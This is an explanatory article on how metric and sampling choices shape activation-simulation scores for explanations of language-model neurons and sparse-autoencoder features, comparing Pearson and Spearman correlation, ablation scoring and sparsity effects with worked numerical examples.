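# How metric and sampling choices change activation-simulation scores for neuron and feature explanations

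## What is an activation-simulation score, and which choices go into it?

An activation-simulation score measures how well a short written explanation predicts the activity of one small part of a language model, such as a neuron or feature. A second language model reads the explanation and a text, then guesses how active that part will be on each word. A statistic compares these guesses with the recorded activity. A score of 1 means that the two match perfectly, up to a change of scale, and a score near 0 means that the explanation didn't help predict the activity. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) because people cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Most neurons and features are inactive on almost every word, so the score also depends heavily on the choice of texts and statistic.

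### Neurons, features and activation density

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many numbers for each one. A neuron is a component that produces one of those numbers, called its activation on that token. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that the OpenAI team set out to explain, has 307,200 neurons.

Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they respond to several unrelated subjects, a property called polysemanticity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that polysemanticity arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network meant to separate these concepts by rewriting the model's internal activations as a combination of many features, with few active at once. Scoring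 works the same way for neurons and SAE features, and "unit" here means either one.

Activation density is the share of tokens in a corpus on which a unit is active, and it is very low for SAE features. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model whose internal vectors have 768 entries. Each SAE had 32 × 768 = 24,576 features and let 32 of them be active on each token, so the average feature was active on one in 768 tokens, or about 0.13%. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, report SAE activations that are nearly 99% sparse, which means a density of around 1%.

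### Explain, simulate, compare

OpenAI ran three steps on every neuron of GPT-2 XL. In the first step, GPT-4 acted as the explainer. It received a few texts, token by token, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short phrase saying what the neuron responds to. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing units and their explanations, has an entry called *oai_token-act-pair* that still offers this format with newer models. One explanation there, for a feature of the model Gemma-2B, is "the beginning of a new text or document".

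In the second step, GPT-4 acts as the simulator. It receives the phrase and a text, without the activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The prediction need not be a whole number. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reuses the original read-out with an open model and describes how it works. The model assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the code takes the probability-weighted average. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to 0 and 0.5 to 8, the prediction is 4.

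The third step compares the two series. Suppose that the explanation is "words for public transport" and the text is a single sentence of eight tokens (the numbers are invented):

| Token | The | ferry | left | before | the | train | arrived | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The simulator found both vehicles, rated the ferry too highly and gave "arrived" some activity that the unit does not have. The usual way to turn this into one number is the Pearson correlation. With *a* for the real activations, *s* for the simulated ones and a bar for an average over tokens, it is

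$$r = \frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(s-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (s-\bar s)^2}}$$

The numerator grows when the two series rise above their own averages on the same tokens. Dividing by the denominator adjusts for how much each series varies, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Here the averages are 1.5 and 2.5, the numerator is 66, and the denominator is about 76.3, so the score is 0.86.

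Multiplying every simulated value by ten, or adding three to each, leaves the score at 0.86. This helps because real activations do not come on a scale from 0 to 10, and the simulator has no information about their actual scale. OpenAI's procedure included a calibration step that fits simulated values to real ones with a straight line. Chen points out that this step cannot change the correlation as long as the line slopes upward.

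A real scoring set contains several texts, and the OpenAI code pools them by joining all their tokens into one list and computing a single correlation. Chen confirmed this by recomputing the scores of 400 neurons from GPT-4's stored predictions, and every score matched the published value to within 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The alternative is to compute one correlation per text and average the results. But if a unit's activation is zero throughout a text, the correlation for that text is undefined, because the activations have no spread and the denominator is zero. A pooled correlation still includes those tokens. Adding a second sentence of eight tokens to the example, with zeros in both rows, raises the score from 0.86 to 0.88.

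### Which texts the original protocol used

The OpenAI team found each neuron's top-activating texts by running a large collection of excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keeping those on which the neuron activated most strongly. Published accounts differ on how many texts were used. Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give 50,000 texts and say that the explanations came from the top 20. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, gives excerpts of 64 tokens and reports that the explainer worked best with the five top-activating texts. Showing more texts brought no significant gain, and including weaker activations lowered the scores. The figures of 20 and 5 are compatible if the team kept 20 texts per neuron and split them into groups of five for the different steps, which would also fit the five top-activating texts in each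 scoring set.

Scoring uses different texts from the ones the explainer received. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the simulation as a prediction on new sequences, and *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the score on held-out data. But the algorithm printed in Bai and Ma's paper gives the same excerpts to the explainer and the simulator. Anyone who followed it exactly would partly be testing whether the explanation summarises those excerpts, including their incidental details.

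The scoring set can be chosen in several ways. A random-only sample consists of five excerpts drawn without regard to the neuron's activations. A top-and-random sample combines five top-activating excerpts with five random ones. A third option is to score only on top-activating texts. Researchers who studied image models did roughly this for a long time, checking whether a description fitted the images that activated a neuron most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) objects that this check covers only a very small portion of a neuron's activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), also on image models, instead computes the correlation over an entire test set of 10,000 inputs.

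Atkinson and Feucht give the team's two reasons for mixing top-activating texts with random ones, even though a purely random sample would better resemble the text that the model ordinarily processes. One is that neurons activate rarely, which makes it hard to get a representative sample of their activations. The SAE densities above illustrate the problem. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens hold 320 tokens, so a feature with a density of one in 768 will be active on 0.4 of them on average. If active tokens were independent of one another, about two such samples in three would contain none, leaving the correlation undefined. A density of 1% yields about three active tokens, which is so few that the score will vary widely from one sample to the next. Including top-activating texts guarantees that the sample contains activations to predict. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes this as accepting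 some bias toward high-activation patterns in exchange for lower variance.

The other reason is polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to five unrelated things, no short phrase will predict its activations well on random text, and a low score reflects the neuron as much as the method. The team wanted to know whether the method would work if someone solved polysemanticity first. A neuron's strongest texts may well share a theme even when its weaker ones do not, so scoring on the strongest texts roughly approximates scoring a unit with a single meaning.

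This second reason is a weaker defence of the mix, because the mix changes what the score measures. A high score on a top-and-random sample mostly reflects how well the explanation describes the neuron at its most active. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, about a third of one percent of the total, and concluded only that these explanations account for most of the neurons' top-activating behaviour.

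Some evidence suggests that the method works better on units that are easier to explain. Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147 on average, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The team then looked for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to explain. They alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the weights to raise the score. The directions reached an average top-and-random score of 0.718. Part of the increase arises because the procedure optimised the same correlation that it reported.

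Bai and Ma report both kinds of score. They use the top-and-random score to test whether a unit responds consistently to what the explanation describes, and the random-only score to test whether it stays inactive on irrelevant text. Researchers have kept using the top-and-random mix long after the first project. Bai and Ma applied it in 2024. In 2026, Chen rescored OpenAI's original top-and-random sets and built new ones from five activating and five random windows per feature.

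### The check against ablation scoring

A correlation registers that a simulated value is wrong, but not whether the error would matter to the model. The OpenAI team therefore also defined an ablation score, which tests the simulation from inside the network. GPT-2 XL processes a text while the simulated activations take the place of the neuron's real ones, and the test measures how far the model's predictions of the next token move. The yardstick is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. In simplified notation, the formula that Atkinson and Feucht give is

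$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{const}}}$$

Each *D* is the JSD between the model's original output and its output after the neuron's activations are replaced, averaged over token positions and texts. In the numerator, the simulated activations replace the real ones. In the denominator, a constant, the neuron's average activation, replaces them. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, 0 if they change it as much as the constant does, and negative if they change it more.

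Unlike correlation, this test gives a lower score when the simulated values are on the wrong scale. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* points out that the simulated numbers go straight into the network, so an 8 on the simulator's scale has to be converted to whatever a strong activation is for that neuron. The test also takes a lot of compute. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard of the two, but the team mostly reported correlations, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy.

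That finding probably supports less than its frequent repetition suggests. A proxy can track the measure it stands in for across many neurons while even the best explanations do poorly in absolute terms. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, reports a similar result from an independent examination of the GPT-4 explanations. It treats each explanation as two claims, that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and that the neuron carries the concept causally through the model. Even for the most confident explanations, error rates on the first claim were high, and tests of the second found little or no causal effect. The causal test is stricter than ablation scoring and different in kind, so it does not refute the proxy result, but it does mean that a high correlation is poor grounds for believing that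 a neuron does what its explanation describes.

### Four choices behind one number

Anyone who repeats the procedure must choose the measure of agreement, the texts, the item the simulator scores, and the activation above which a unit counts as active.

Pearson correlation is still the usual measure, and both *NeuronScope* and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) define their simulation scores by it. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. Recall and precision ignore the size of the activations. Recall is the share of the unit's active tokens that the explanation picks out, and precision is the share of the picked-out tokens on which the unit is active. If any value above zero counts as active, the explanation picks out "ferry", "train" and "arrived" in the ferry sentence. Recall is then 100% and precision is 67%, while the Pearson correlation for the same phrase and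 the same eight tokens is 0.86.

Choosing texts for scoring involves deciding how long they should be as well as how many should come from the top of the distribution. Bai and Ma compared the neurons of small GPT-2-style models with SAE features trained on the same models. The features scored about the same as the neurons on the longer excerpts of the OpenAI method, but higher than the neurons on the much shorter excerpts of a scoring method from Anthropic. Bai and Ma attribute this to sparsity, which leaves a feature with very few active tokens in a long text. That is plausible, though the two methods may differ in more than excerpt length.

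The scored item can be a token or a whole text. If the simulator gives one value for the whole ferry sentence, its mistake about "arrived" disappears, since the sentence does activate the unit. Some tests work only on whole texts, including the yes-or-no test that the research group EleutherAI calls detection and the score used by Cui and colleagues, which is the percentage of correct predictions about whole samples. Papers are not always clear about which item they scored. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* defines its simulation score on token-level activations, but with the prompt printed beside the definition, the simulator would give one number per text. Two studies can therefore both report a Pearson simulation score even though one correlated values for tokens and the other correlated values for whole texts.

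Recall, precision and activation density all require a threshold for counting a token as "active". Pearson correlation has the advantage of not needing one. If the threshold in the example rises from zero to five for both real and simulated values, only "train" is truly active, but "ferry" and "train" both have simulated values above the threshold, so precision drops from 67% to 50%. Zero is a natural threshold for SAE features because most SAEs output exact zeros. GPT-2's neurons almost never do, so any threshold for them is a matter of judgement. Even for SAE features, practice varies, sometimes within a single pipeline. In the yes-or-no tests stored on Neuronpedia, Chen found one step that marks every token at or above 30% of the text's maximum and another that counts all active tokens. On GPT-2 features, the first rule gives 1.9 tokens per text and the second, after rounding up, gives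 3.6. On features of the larger model Gemma-2-2B, where the texts are longer, the rules give 9.2 and 19.9.

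## What does Pearson correlation reward when a feature is almost always silent?

Pearson correlation needs no threshold for counting a token as active, but it weights tokens very unequally. When a unit is silent on almost every token, one or two strong activations can determine most of the score. An explanation that accounts for them will then score well even if it misses every other token on which the unit is active.

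### Why the largest activations dominate

Each token adds one product to the numerator of the correlation: the distance of its real activation from the average, times the distance of its simulated activation from the average. On a sparse unit both averages usually sit close to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, and on average fewer than 300 of those features were active on a given token. The average feature was therefore active on fewer than one token in 100,000. When both averages are near zero, a silent token that the simulator also leaves silent adds almost nothing, and the formula comes down to approximately

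$$r \approx \frac{\sum a\,s}{\sqrt{\sum a^2}\,\sqrt{\sum s^2}}$$

A scoring set that includes top-activating texts is denser than ordinary text, so the approximation is rougher there, but it still shows which tokens affect the score most. The denominator includes the sum of the squared real activations, Σ*a*², so a token with activation 10 adds 100 to the sum, while a token with activation 1 adds 1. If a simulator predicts some of the active tokens perfectly and gives zero to all the others, its score is about the square root of those tokens' share of Σ*a*². Perfect predictions on tokens that make up 90% of the sum are enough for a score of about 0.95, however few those tokens are.

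### One active token in ten beats all ten

Take a scoring set of 640 tokens, which is what ten excerpts of 64 tokens come to. In this invented case, one token has activation 10, nine have activation 1 and the other 630 have activation 0. The average is 19/640, or about 0.03. The squared distances from this average add up to 108.4, and almost all of that comes from a single token:

| Tokens | Activation | Share of active tokens | Share of the squared distances |
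|---|---|---|---|
| 1 peak | 10 | 10% | 91.7% |
| 9 weak | 1 | 90% | 7.8% |
| 630 silent | 0 | – | 0.5% |

Suppose three explanations lead the simulator to choose different tokens, and it predicts 1 for each chosen token and 0 for the rest. The correlation's numerator is the sum of the real activations on the chosen tokens, minus a small correction for the average. If the simulator chooses only the peak token, the numerator is 10 − 0.03 = 9.97. The denominator is the spread of the real activations, √108.4 = 10.41, times the spread of the predictions.

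| Tokens the simulator picks | Numerator | Spread of the predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peak only | 9.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| The nine weak tokens only | 8.73 | 2.98 | 0.28 |
| All ten active tokens | 18.70 | 3.14 | 0.57 |

The explanation that finds only the strongest of the ten active tokens scores 0.96, while the one that finds all ten with no false alarms scores 0.57. Adding the nine weak tokens nearly doubles the numerator of the correlation but more than triples the spread of the predictions, which is in the denominator. The score falls because the simulator predicts the same activation for all ten tokens, when nine of them are barely active.

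Correctly marking a weak token as active can lower the score almost as much as wrongly marking a silent one. A simulator that picks only the peak scores 0.96. Adding a weak token lowers the score to 0.74, and adding a silent token instead lowers it to 0.68. A second token predicted at the same level as the peak raises the score only if its real activation is above about 4.1. When the simulator has already picked many tokens, another one raises the score only if its real activation is above about half of their average.

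This happens because the errors are squared. A simulator that predicts 10 on the peak and 0 elsewhere has the same total absolute error, 9, as one that predicts 1 on all ten active tokens, but its total squared error is 9 rather than 81.

A simulator can avoid most of the penalty by predicting lower activations for weaker tokens. If it gives the peak an 8 and each weak token a 2, the score for all ten tokens rises from 0.57 to 0.94, slightly below the score for the peak alone. But a short explanation often lacks the information needed to make these distinctions. For example, "words for public transport" doesn't indicate that the feature is ten times as active on "train" as on "ferry".

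EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. Its reasoning is that if a feature responds to the word "stop" in only some contexts, a simulator could mark the word in every context and still correlate well with the feature. This may be true if the scored texts contain few uses of "stop" where the feature is silent. But in the example above, the prediction with 10% recall scores higher than the one with 100% recall.

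### How uneven the activations have to be

The example depends on a peak ten times as high as the other activations. If the nine weak tokens had activation 5 instead of 1, picking only the peak would score 0.55 and picking all ten would score 0.96. Sparsity alone therefore does not make the peak dominate the score, because the unit's non-zero activations must also differ greatly in size.

A short formula shows how much they must differ. Let *p* be the share of scored tokens on which the unit is active, and let κ be the standard deviation of the non-zero activations divided by their mean. A simulator that picks exactly the active tokens, all at one level, scores

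$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+\kappa^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}} \quad \text{for small } p$$

Chen derives this expression for texts in which only the centre token is active, but the algebra does not depend on where the active tokens are. In the worked example, the non-zero activations have a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 2.7, so κ is 1.42 and the score is 0.57.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAE features are so sparse that a yes-or-no predictor could capture most of their variance by giving the average non-zero activation wherever it expects the feature to be active and zero elsewhere. The share of variance that such a predictor captures is the square of the correlation. At low densities, *p* drops out of the formula for this share, leaving 1/(1 + κ²), which is more than half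 only if κ is below 1. Perfect yes-or-no predictions capture 33% of the variance in the worked example and 93% in the version where the weak tokens have activation 5.

Real features may often be closer to the second version. Paulo and colleagues compared several scoring methods on the same 800 explanations and found that fuzzing, a yes-or-no test in which a judge says whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation, agreed best with simulation. They attribute this to sparsity, since when a feature is rarely active, simulation is mostly a matter of finding the active tokens. Another of their results suggests that the size of the predictions matters too. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar fuzzing scores to the same explanations, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average. Claude may be better at judging how strong an activation should be, although simulation is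 also harder in other ways because it requires a separate prediction for every token.

Some evidence suggests that activation is also concentrated within texts. Chen studied 50 features of GPT-2 small, using 17-token snippets that Neuronpedia had mostly cut around an activation peak. On average, the centre token accounted for 68% of a feature's total activation. This does not determine κ, which also depends on how much the peaks differ between texts.

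### What a change of scale does to the score

The formula shows why rescaling or shifting the predictions leaves the score unchanged. If every simulated value *s* becomes α*s* + β, with α above zero, the average becomes α*s̄* + β. Subtracting the average cancels β and leaves each distance from the average multiplied by α. The numerator and the spread of the predictions in the denominator are therefore both multiplied by α, so the score stays the same.

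In OpenAI's calibration step, α is the slope of the fitted line and β is its intercept. A positive α doesn't change the correlation score, but a negative α reverses its sign, because the numerator changes sign and the spread in the denominator does not. A score of −0.2 would become 0.2. If the line is fitted to the scored tokens by least squares, α is negative only when the correlation is already negative. Calibration would then make an explanation that predicts the wrong tokens appear to predict the right ones, which is a reason to compute the correlation from the uncalibrated values.

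A change of scale that bends the predictions is different. As Chen shows, increasing transformations that do not follow a straight line generally alter the score. The graded prediction from the worked example, with 8 on the peak and 2 on each weak token, shows by how much:

| Change to the predictions | Peak | Weak tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Multiply by 10 and add 3 | 83 | 23 | 0.94 |
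| Square | 64 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Take the square root | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

After the second change, the silent tokens have a value of 3. All four predictions put the tokens in the same order, so a rank correlation would not distinguish them. Squaring raises the Pearson score because it brings the ratio between the peak and the weak tokens closer to the true ten to one, and the square root lowers the score by shrinking that ratio. A prediction with only two distinct values, such as yes or no, keeps its score under any increasing change, because any such change to two values is linear.

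To score explanations, Chen replaced the usual simulator with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers it is given instead of writing text. Jev spread its probability over ten ordered levels for each token, and Chen used the probability-weighted average level as the prediction. These predictions need no calibration, because Pearson correlation is the same whether the levels run from 0 to 9 or from 10 to 100 in equal steps. But the equal spacing is itself a choice, and if the top level stood for ten times the activation of the level below it, the same answers from Jev would give a different score.

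### When there is no score

Pearson correlation is undefined if the simulator's predictions or the unit's activations never vary. An explanation that leads the simulator to predict 0 on all 640 tokens therefore gets no score, even though it fails to identify the ten active tokens.

How a researcher treats such cases affects the average over many units. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations average 0.30 and the other 20 have no score. Leaving out the 20 gives an average of 0.30, and counting them as zeros gives 0.24. Leaving them out is reasonable if the unit was silent in the sample, because there was nothing to predict. If the unit was active and only the simulator's output was constant, leaving them out favours explanations that predict nothing.

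A simulator that averages over probabilities will rarely predict exactly the same number on every token, but it may come close. Because correlation ignores scale, tiny differences between its predictions affect the score as much as large ones in the same pattern. A simulator that predicts 0.01 on the peak and 0 on every other token scores 0.96, the same as if it had predicted 10 on the peak. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether the simulator predicted a strong activation or almost none.

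### Do strong activations deserve the extra weight?

The correlation's emphasis on peaks would be harmless, or even useful, if strong activations were what mattered and weak ones were largely noise. Templeton and colleagues argue that a feature's largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and they don't expect very weak ones to be especially meaningful. They had observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero could make the remaining weak activations fit the feature's interpretation better, without substantially increasing the SAE's reconstruction error.

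The structure of an SAE partly supports this view. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write a model's internal vector as a sum of feature directions, each with length one and multiplied by that feature's activation, so an activation of 10 adds a vector ten times as long as an activation of 1. Measured by length, the peak in the worked example contributes 10 and the nine weak tokens together contribute 9, but the correlation's squared weighting gives them 92% and 8% of the weight. That weighting would be right only if the effect on the model grew with the square of the activation.

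There is little direct evidence on that point. In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences behaviour in a way that fits its interpretation. But that value is far above any that occurs naturally, so the experiment does not compare the effects of strong and weak activations in ordinary text.

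The experiment in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* makes that comparison for an image classifier, ResNet-50. The researchers set each neuron to zero in turn and measured how far the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They then added up the changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most:

| Images, from the most activating down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
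|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% had nearly eight times the effect of an average image, which is consistent with the claim that strong activations matter more individually. But together, those images accounted for very little of the neuron's total effect. The effect was more concentrated in deeper layers, with the top 10% of images accounting for 12% of it in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers.

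These figures do not carry over directly to SAE features, because ResNet-50 neurons are active to some degree on most images, while an SAE feature is active on only a small fraction of tokens. The whole effect of setting the feature to zero comes from those tokens. The relevant question is how that effect divides between strong and weak activations, and the ResNet experiment can only suggest that the weak ones may have a sizeable combined effect.

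In the Gemma-2-2B texts that Chen examined, about half of the active tokens had activations below 30% of the strongest in their text. Each of these weaker tokens adds less than 9% as much to the sum of squares as the strongest token does. The figure comes from only 12 features, but it illustrates how a score can depend largely on a minority of the tokens that activate a unit.

### How well explanations hold at low activation levels

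Explanations tend to fit weak activations worse. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text around an activation matched the feature's description, using about 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations all matched closely, and weaker ones matched less well. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all references to that bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. The team chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the decline might be steeper for a typical feature.

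Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger test. For each of more than 500 features, they divided the activating texts into ten equal groups by activation strength. A judge saw ten texts from each group and 100 texts on which the feature was silent, and used the explanation to decide which ones activated the feature. Accuracy was lower in the weaker groups. It fell most for model-written explanations based only on top-activating texts, although these were the best at ruling out silent texts. Accuracy fell less for explanations based on the whole range of activations, but these were sometimes too broad. As Paulo and colleagues point out, scoring only on the most strongly activating texts would hide this difference. A Pearson correlation can partly hide it even when the sample includes weak texts. In the worked example, the single peak is the strongest tenth of the active tokens,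 and an explanation can fail on the other nine tenths and still score 0.96.

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the worse fit, and the meaning of the failure depends on which one applies. The SAE may not separate features cleanly, or features with overlapping directions may interfere with one another. In those cases the weak activations are partly noise, and it is fair to give them little weight. The activation may instead track the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to that concept. Weak activations would then be meaningful, and a good explanation would have to describe how the text changes with activation strength. Or the explanation may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. Peak dominance is most harmful in this last case, because it removes most of the penalty on the tokens that would expose the error.

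Two neurons from the ResNet-50 study show how much lower activations can differ from peak ones. One responds to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths, so an explanation based on its peaks would have the right subject but be too narrow. The other responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. "Snow and skiing" would describe its peaks well but omit the dog-like animals. The researchers therefore write each explanation as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to all of the neuron's activations. For the second neuron, the sum begins with 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". Unlike a plain phrase, the weights indicate how strongly the neuron should respond to each concept.

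## What changes when ranks replace activation values?

A rank correlation takes away the extra weight of the peaks by comparing only the order of the activations and ignoring their size. The most common one is Spearman correlation. To compute it, a researcher ranks the tokens by real activation, from the lowest upward, ranks them again by simulated activation, and takes the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. Tokens with equal values share the average of the ranks that they occupy together. In the ferry sentence, six tokens have a real activation of 0, so they occupy ranks 1 to 6 and each gets 3.5:

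| Token | The | ferry | left | before | the | train | arrived | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by real activation | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rank by simulated activation | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |

The Spearman and Pearson correlations are both 0.86 to two decimal places. They agree here because a quarter of the tokens are active and the stronger activation is only twice the weaker one.

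*Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) lists sensitivity to outliers and to transformations of the data among the weaknesses of Pearson correlation. Using ranks avoids both. Ranks also suit predictions on a coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 0 to 9, because it doesn't matter whether an 8 stands for twice the activation of a 4 or ten times as much.

On the invented set of 640 tokens, with one peak of 10, nine weak activations of 1 and 630 silent tokens, the change of measure moves the explanation that finds only the peak from first place to last:

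| Tokens the simulator picks | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| The peak only | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| The nine weak tokens only | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| All ten active tokens | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The silent tokens share rank 315.5, the weak tokens share rank 635 and the peak has rank 640. A weak token is therefore almost 320 ranks above a silent one and only five below the peak.

### How Anthropic used rank correlation

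Bricken and colleagues chose Spearman correlation when they compared 4,096 SAE features with the 512 neurons of a small one-layer model. Claude 2 wrote an explanation for each unit and then, in a separate session, predicted activations from 0 to 9 for 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each, which makes 540 predictions per unit. The sample differed from OpenAI's:

| Source of the excerpts | Number |
|---|---|
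| Highest range of activation | 6 |
| Twelve other ranges, two from each | 24 |
| Random text | 10 |
| The unit's top-activating tokens in other contexts | 20 |

The last group tests whether an explanation is too broad. If a feature responds to "the" only in writing about machine learning, an explanation that mentions just the word will produce false positives on "the" in other texts.

Bricken and colleagues considered completely random text the most principled choice, but they drew half of the excerpts from across the activation range to get a more accurate correlation and to avoid focusing on the strongest activations, where many neurons that respond to several subjects appear to respond to only one. They thought OpenAI's mix of top-activating and random texts effectively tests whether the simulator can tell a sparse feature's large activations from zero. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*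 (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) classifies Anthropic's scores as top-and-random, which leaves out the 24 excerpts from outside the top activation range.

Features scored significantly higher than neurons. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0, the correlation was undefined, and the researchers counted it as zero. They also computed Pearson correlations and found almost identical distributions and conclusions, probably in part because of the sampling. If the active tokens in a sample are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, no single peak can dominate the Pearson score, and a perfect yes-or-no prediction scores about 0.87, compared with 0.57 in the worked example.

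This sample contains far more activity than ordinary text, so Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting the tokens. Each token from a random excerpt had a weight of 1, and each token from an activation range had a weight equal to the feature's density times the share of its activations in that range. With typical densities between one in a thousand and one in a million, almost all the weight fell on the random excerpts, and many features' scores dropped close to zero. An explanation could score well by predicting zero almost everywhere, while even a small rate of false alarms lowered the score sharply. Neurons' scores fell less, which the researchers attribute to neurons being active more often in the random excerpts. On average, 46% of a neuron's activations in those excerpts were above zero, compared with 12% of a feature's. Even 12% is surprisingly high for features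 with such low densities, so the random excerpts may not have been entirely independent of the features.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used the same pipeline on Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3 Opus as explainer and simulator. They compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and the features again scored significantly higher on average.

The first study also gives a reason not to read such scores as evidence of what a model has learned. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the small model's weights, trained an SAE on the shuffled model and scored its features in the same way. These features had a higher median score than those from the trained model. Many of them responded to one particular token, even at their weakest activations, which made them trivial to predict.

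### A ceiling on sparse units

Ranks exaggerate small differences between a simulator's predictions for tokens on which the unit is silent. Suppose the simulator places every active token above every silent one and orders the active tokens correctly, but predicts 0.013 for one silent token, 0.021 for the next, and so on. These differences hardly affect a Pearson correlation, but in a Spearman correlation they spread the silent tokens over hundreds of ranks, even though their real activations are tied.

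To find the highest possible score, let *n* be the number of tokens and *p* the fraction of them on which the unit is active, so that the unit is inactive on *t* = (1 − *p*)*n* tokens.

First, ranks from 1 to *n* without ties have squared distances from their average that add up to (*n*³ − *n*)/12. Giving *t* of the tokens the same average rank reduces the sum by (*t*³ − *t*)/12. If the active tokens all have different activations, the sums for the real ranks (*A*) and the simulated ranks (*S*) are

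$$A = \frac{(n^3-n)-(t^3-t)}{12}, \qquad S = \frac{n^3-n}{12}$$

Second, the numerator of the correlation equals *A*. Each active token has the same rank in both lists. The silent tokens have simulated ranks from 1 to *t*, whose average is the rank they share in the real list, so their deviations from that rank sum to zero.

Third, dividing by the two spreads gives

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{A}{\sqrt{A}\,\sqrt{S}} = \sqrt{\frac{A}{S}} \approx \sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

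Among predictions without ties, no other order can score higher. The cube also appears in the general formula for tied data. *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support* (Ornstein and Lyhagen, 2016) shows that the spread of each variable's ranks depends on 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of its distinct values. For a sparse unit, the cubed share of zeros makes up nearly all of that sum.

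| Share of tokens that are active | Highest Spearman score without ties in the predictions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.17 |
| 0.13% (one in 768) | 0.06 |

With 10 active tokens in 1,000, a simulator that orders them perfectly scores 0.17. When the fraction of active tokens, *p*, is small, the maximum score is about √(3*p*), so a unit that is active a quarter as often can score only half as high. Averaging these scores over many units would make the sparser ones look less well explained, even if every explanation were perfect.

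Using ranks also shrinks the score difference between good and bad predictions, which is a bigger problem than low scores alone. If the simulator gives its ten highest predictions to silent tokens and ranks the ten active tokens just below them, its score falls only from 0.172 to 0.169.

One possible correction is to compare each score with the highest attainable value. Arends, Lyu and colleagues (2025) recommend this for data with many zeros in *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data*. In their example, 94% of an insurer's customers had made no motor claim and 91% had made no home claim. Their version of Spearman's coefficient does not correct for ties and could not exceed about 0.17 for these data, so the observed value of 0.0031 should be judged against that maximum instead of 1. For the simulator with ten false alarms at the top, however, dividing 0.169 by the highest attainable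 value gives 0.98, which looks excellent even though none of the ten highest predictions is on an active token.

### Rounding can turn 0.21 into 1.00

The ceiling disappears if the simulator predicts exactly the same value for all the silent tokens. In the worked example with 640 tokens, a simulator that predicts 8 for the peak, 2 for each weak token and various values between 0 and 0.05 for the silent ones gets a Pearson score of 0.94 and a Spearman score of 0.21. Rounding every prediction to the nearest whole number turns the small values into zeros. The Pearson score stays at 0.94, but the Spearman score rises to 1.00 because the predicted and actual activations now have identical ranks.

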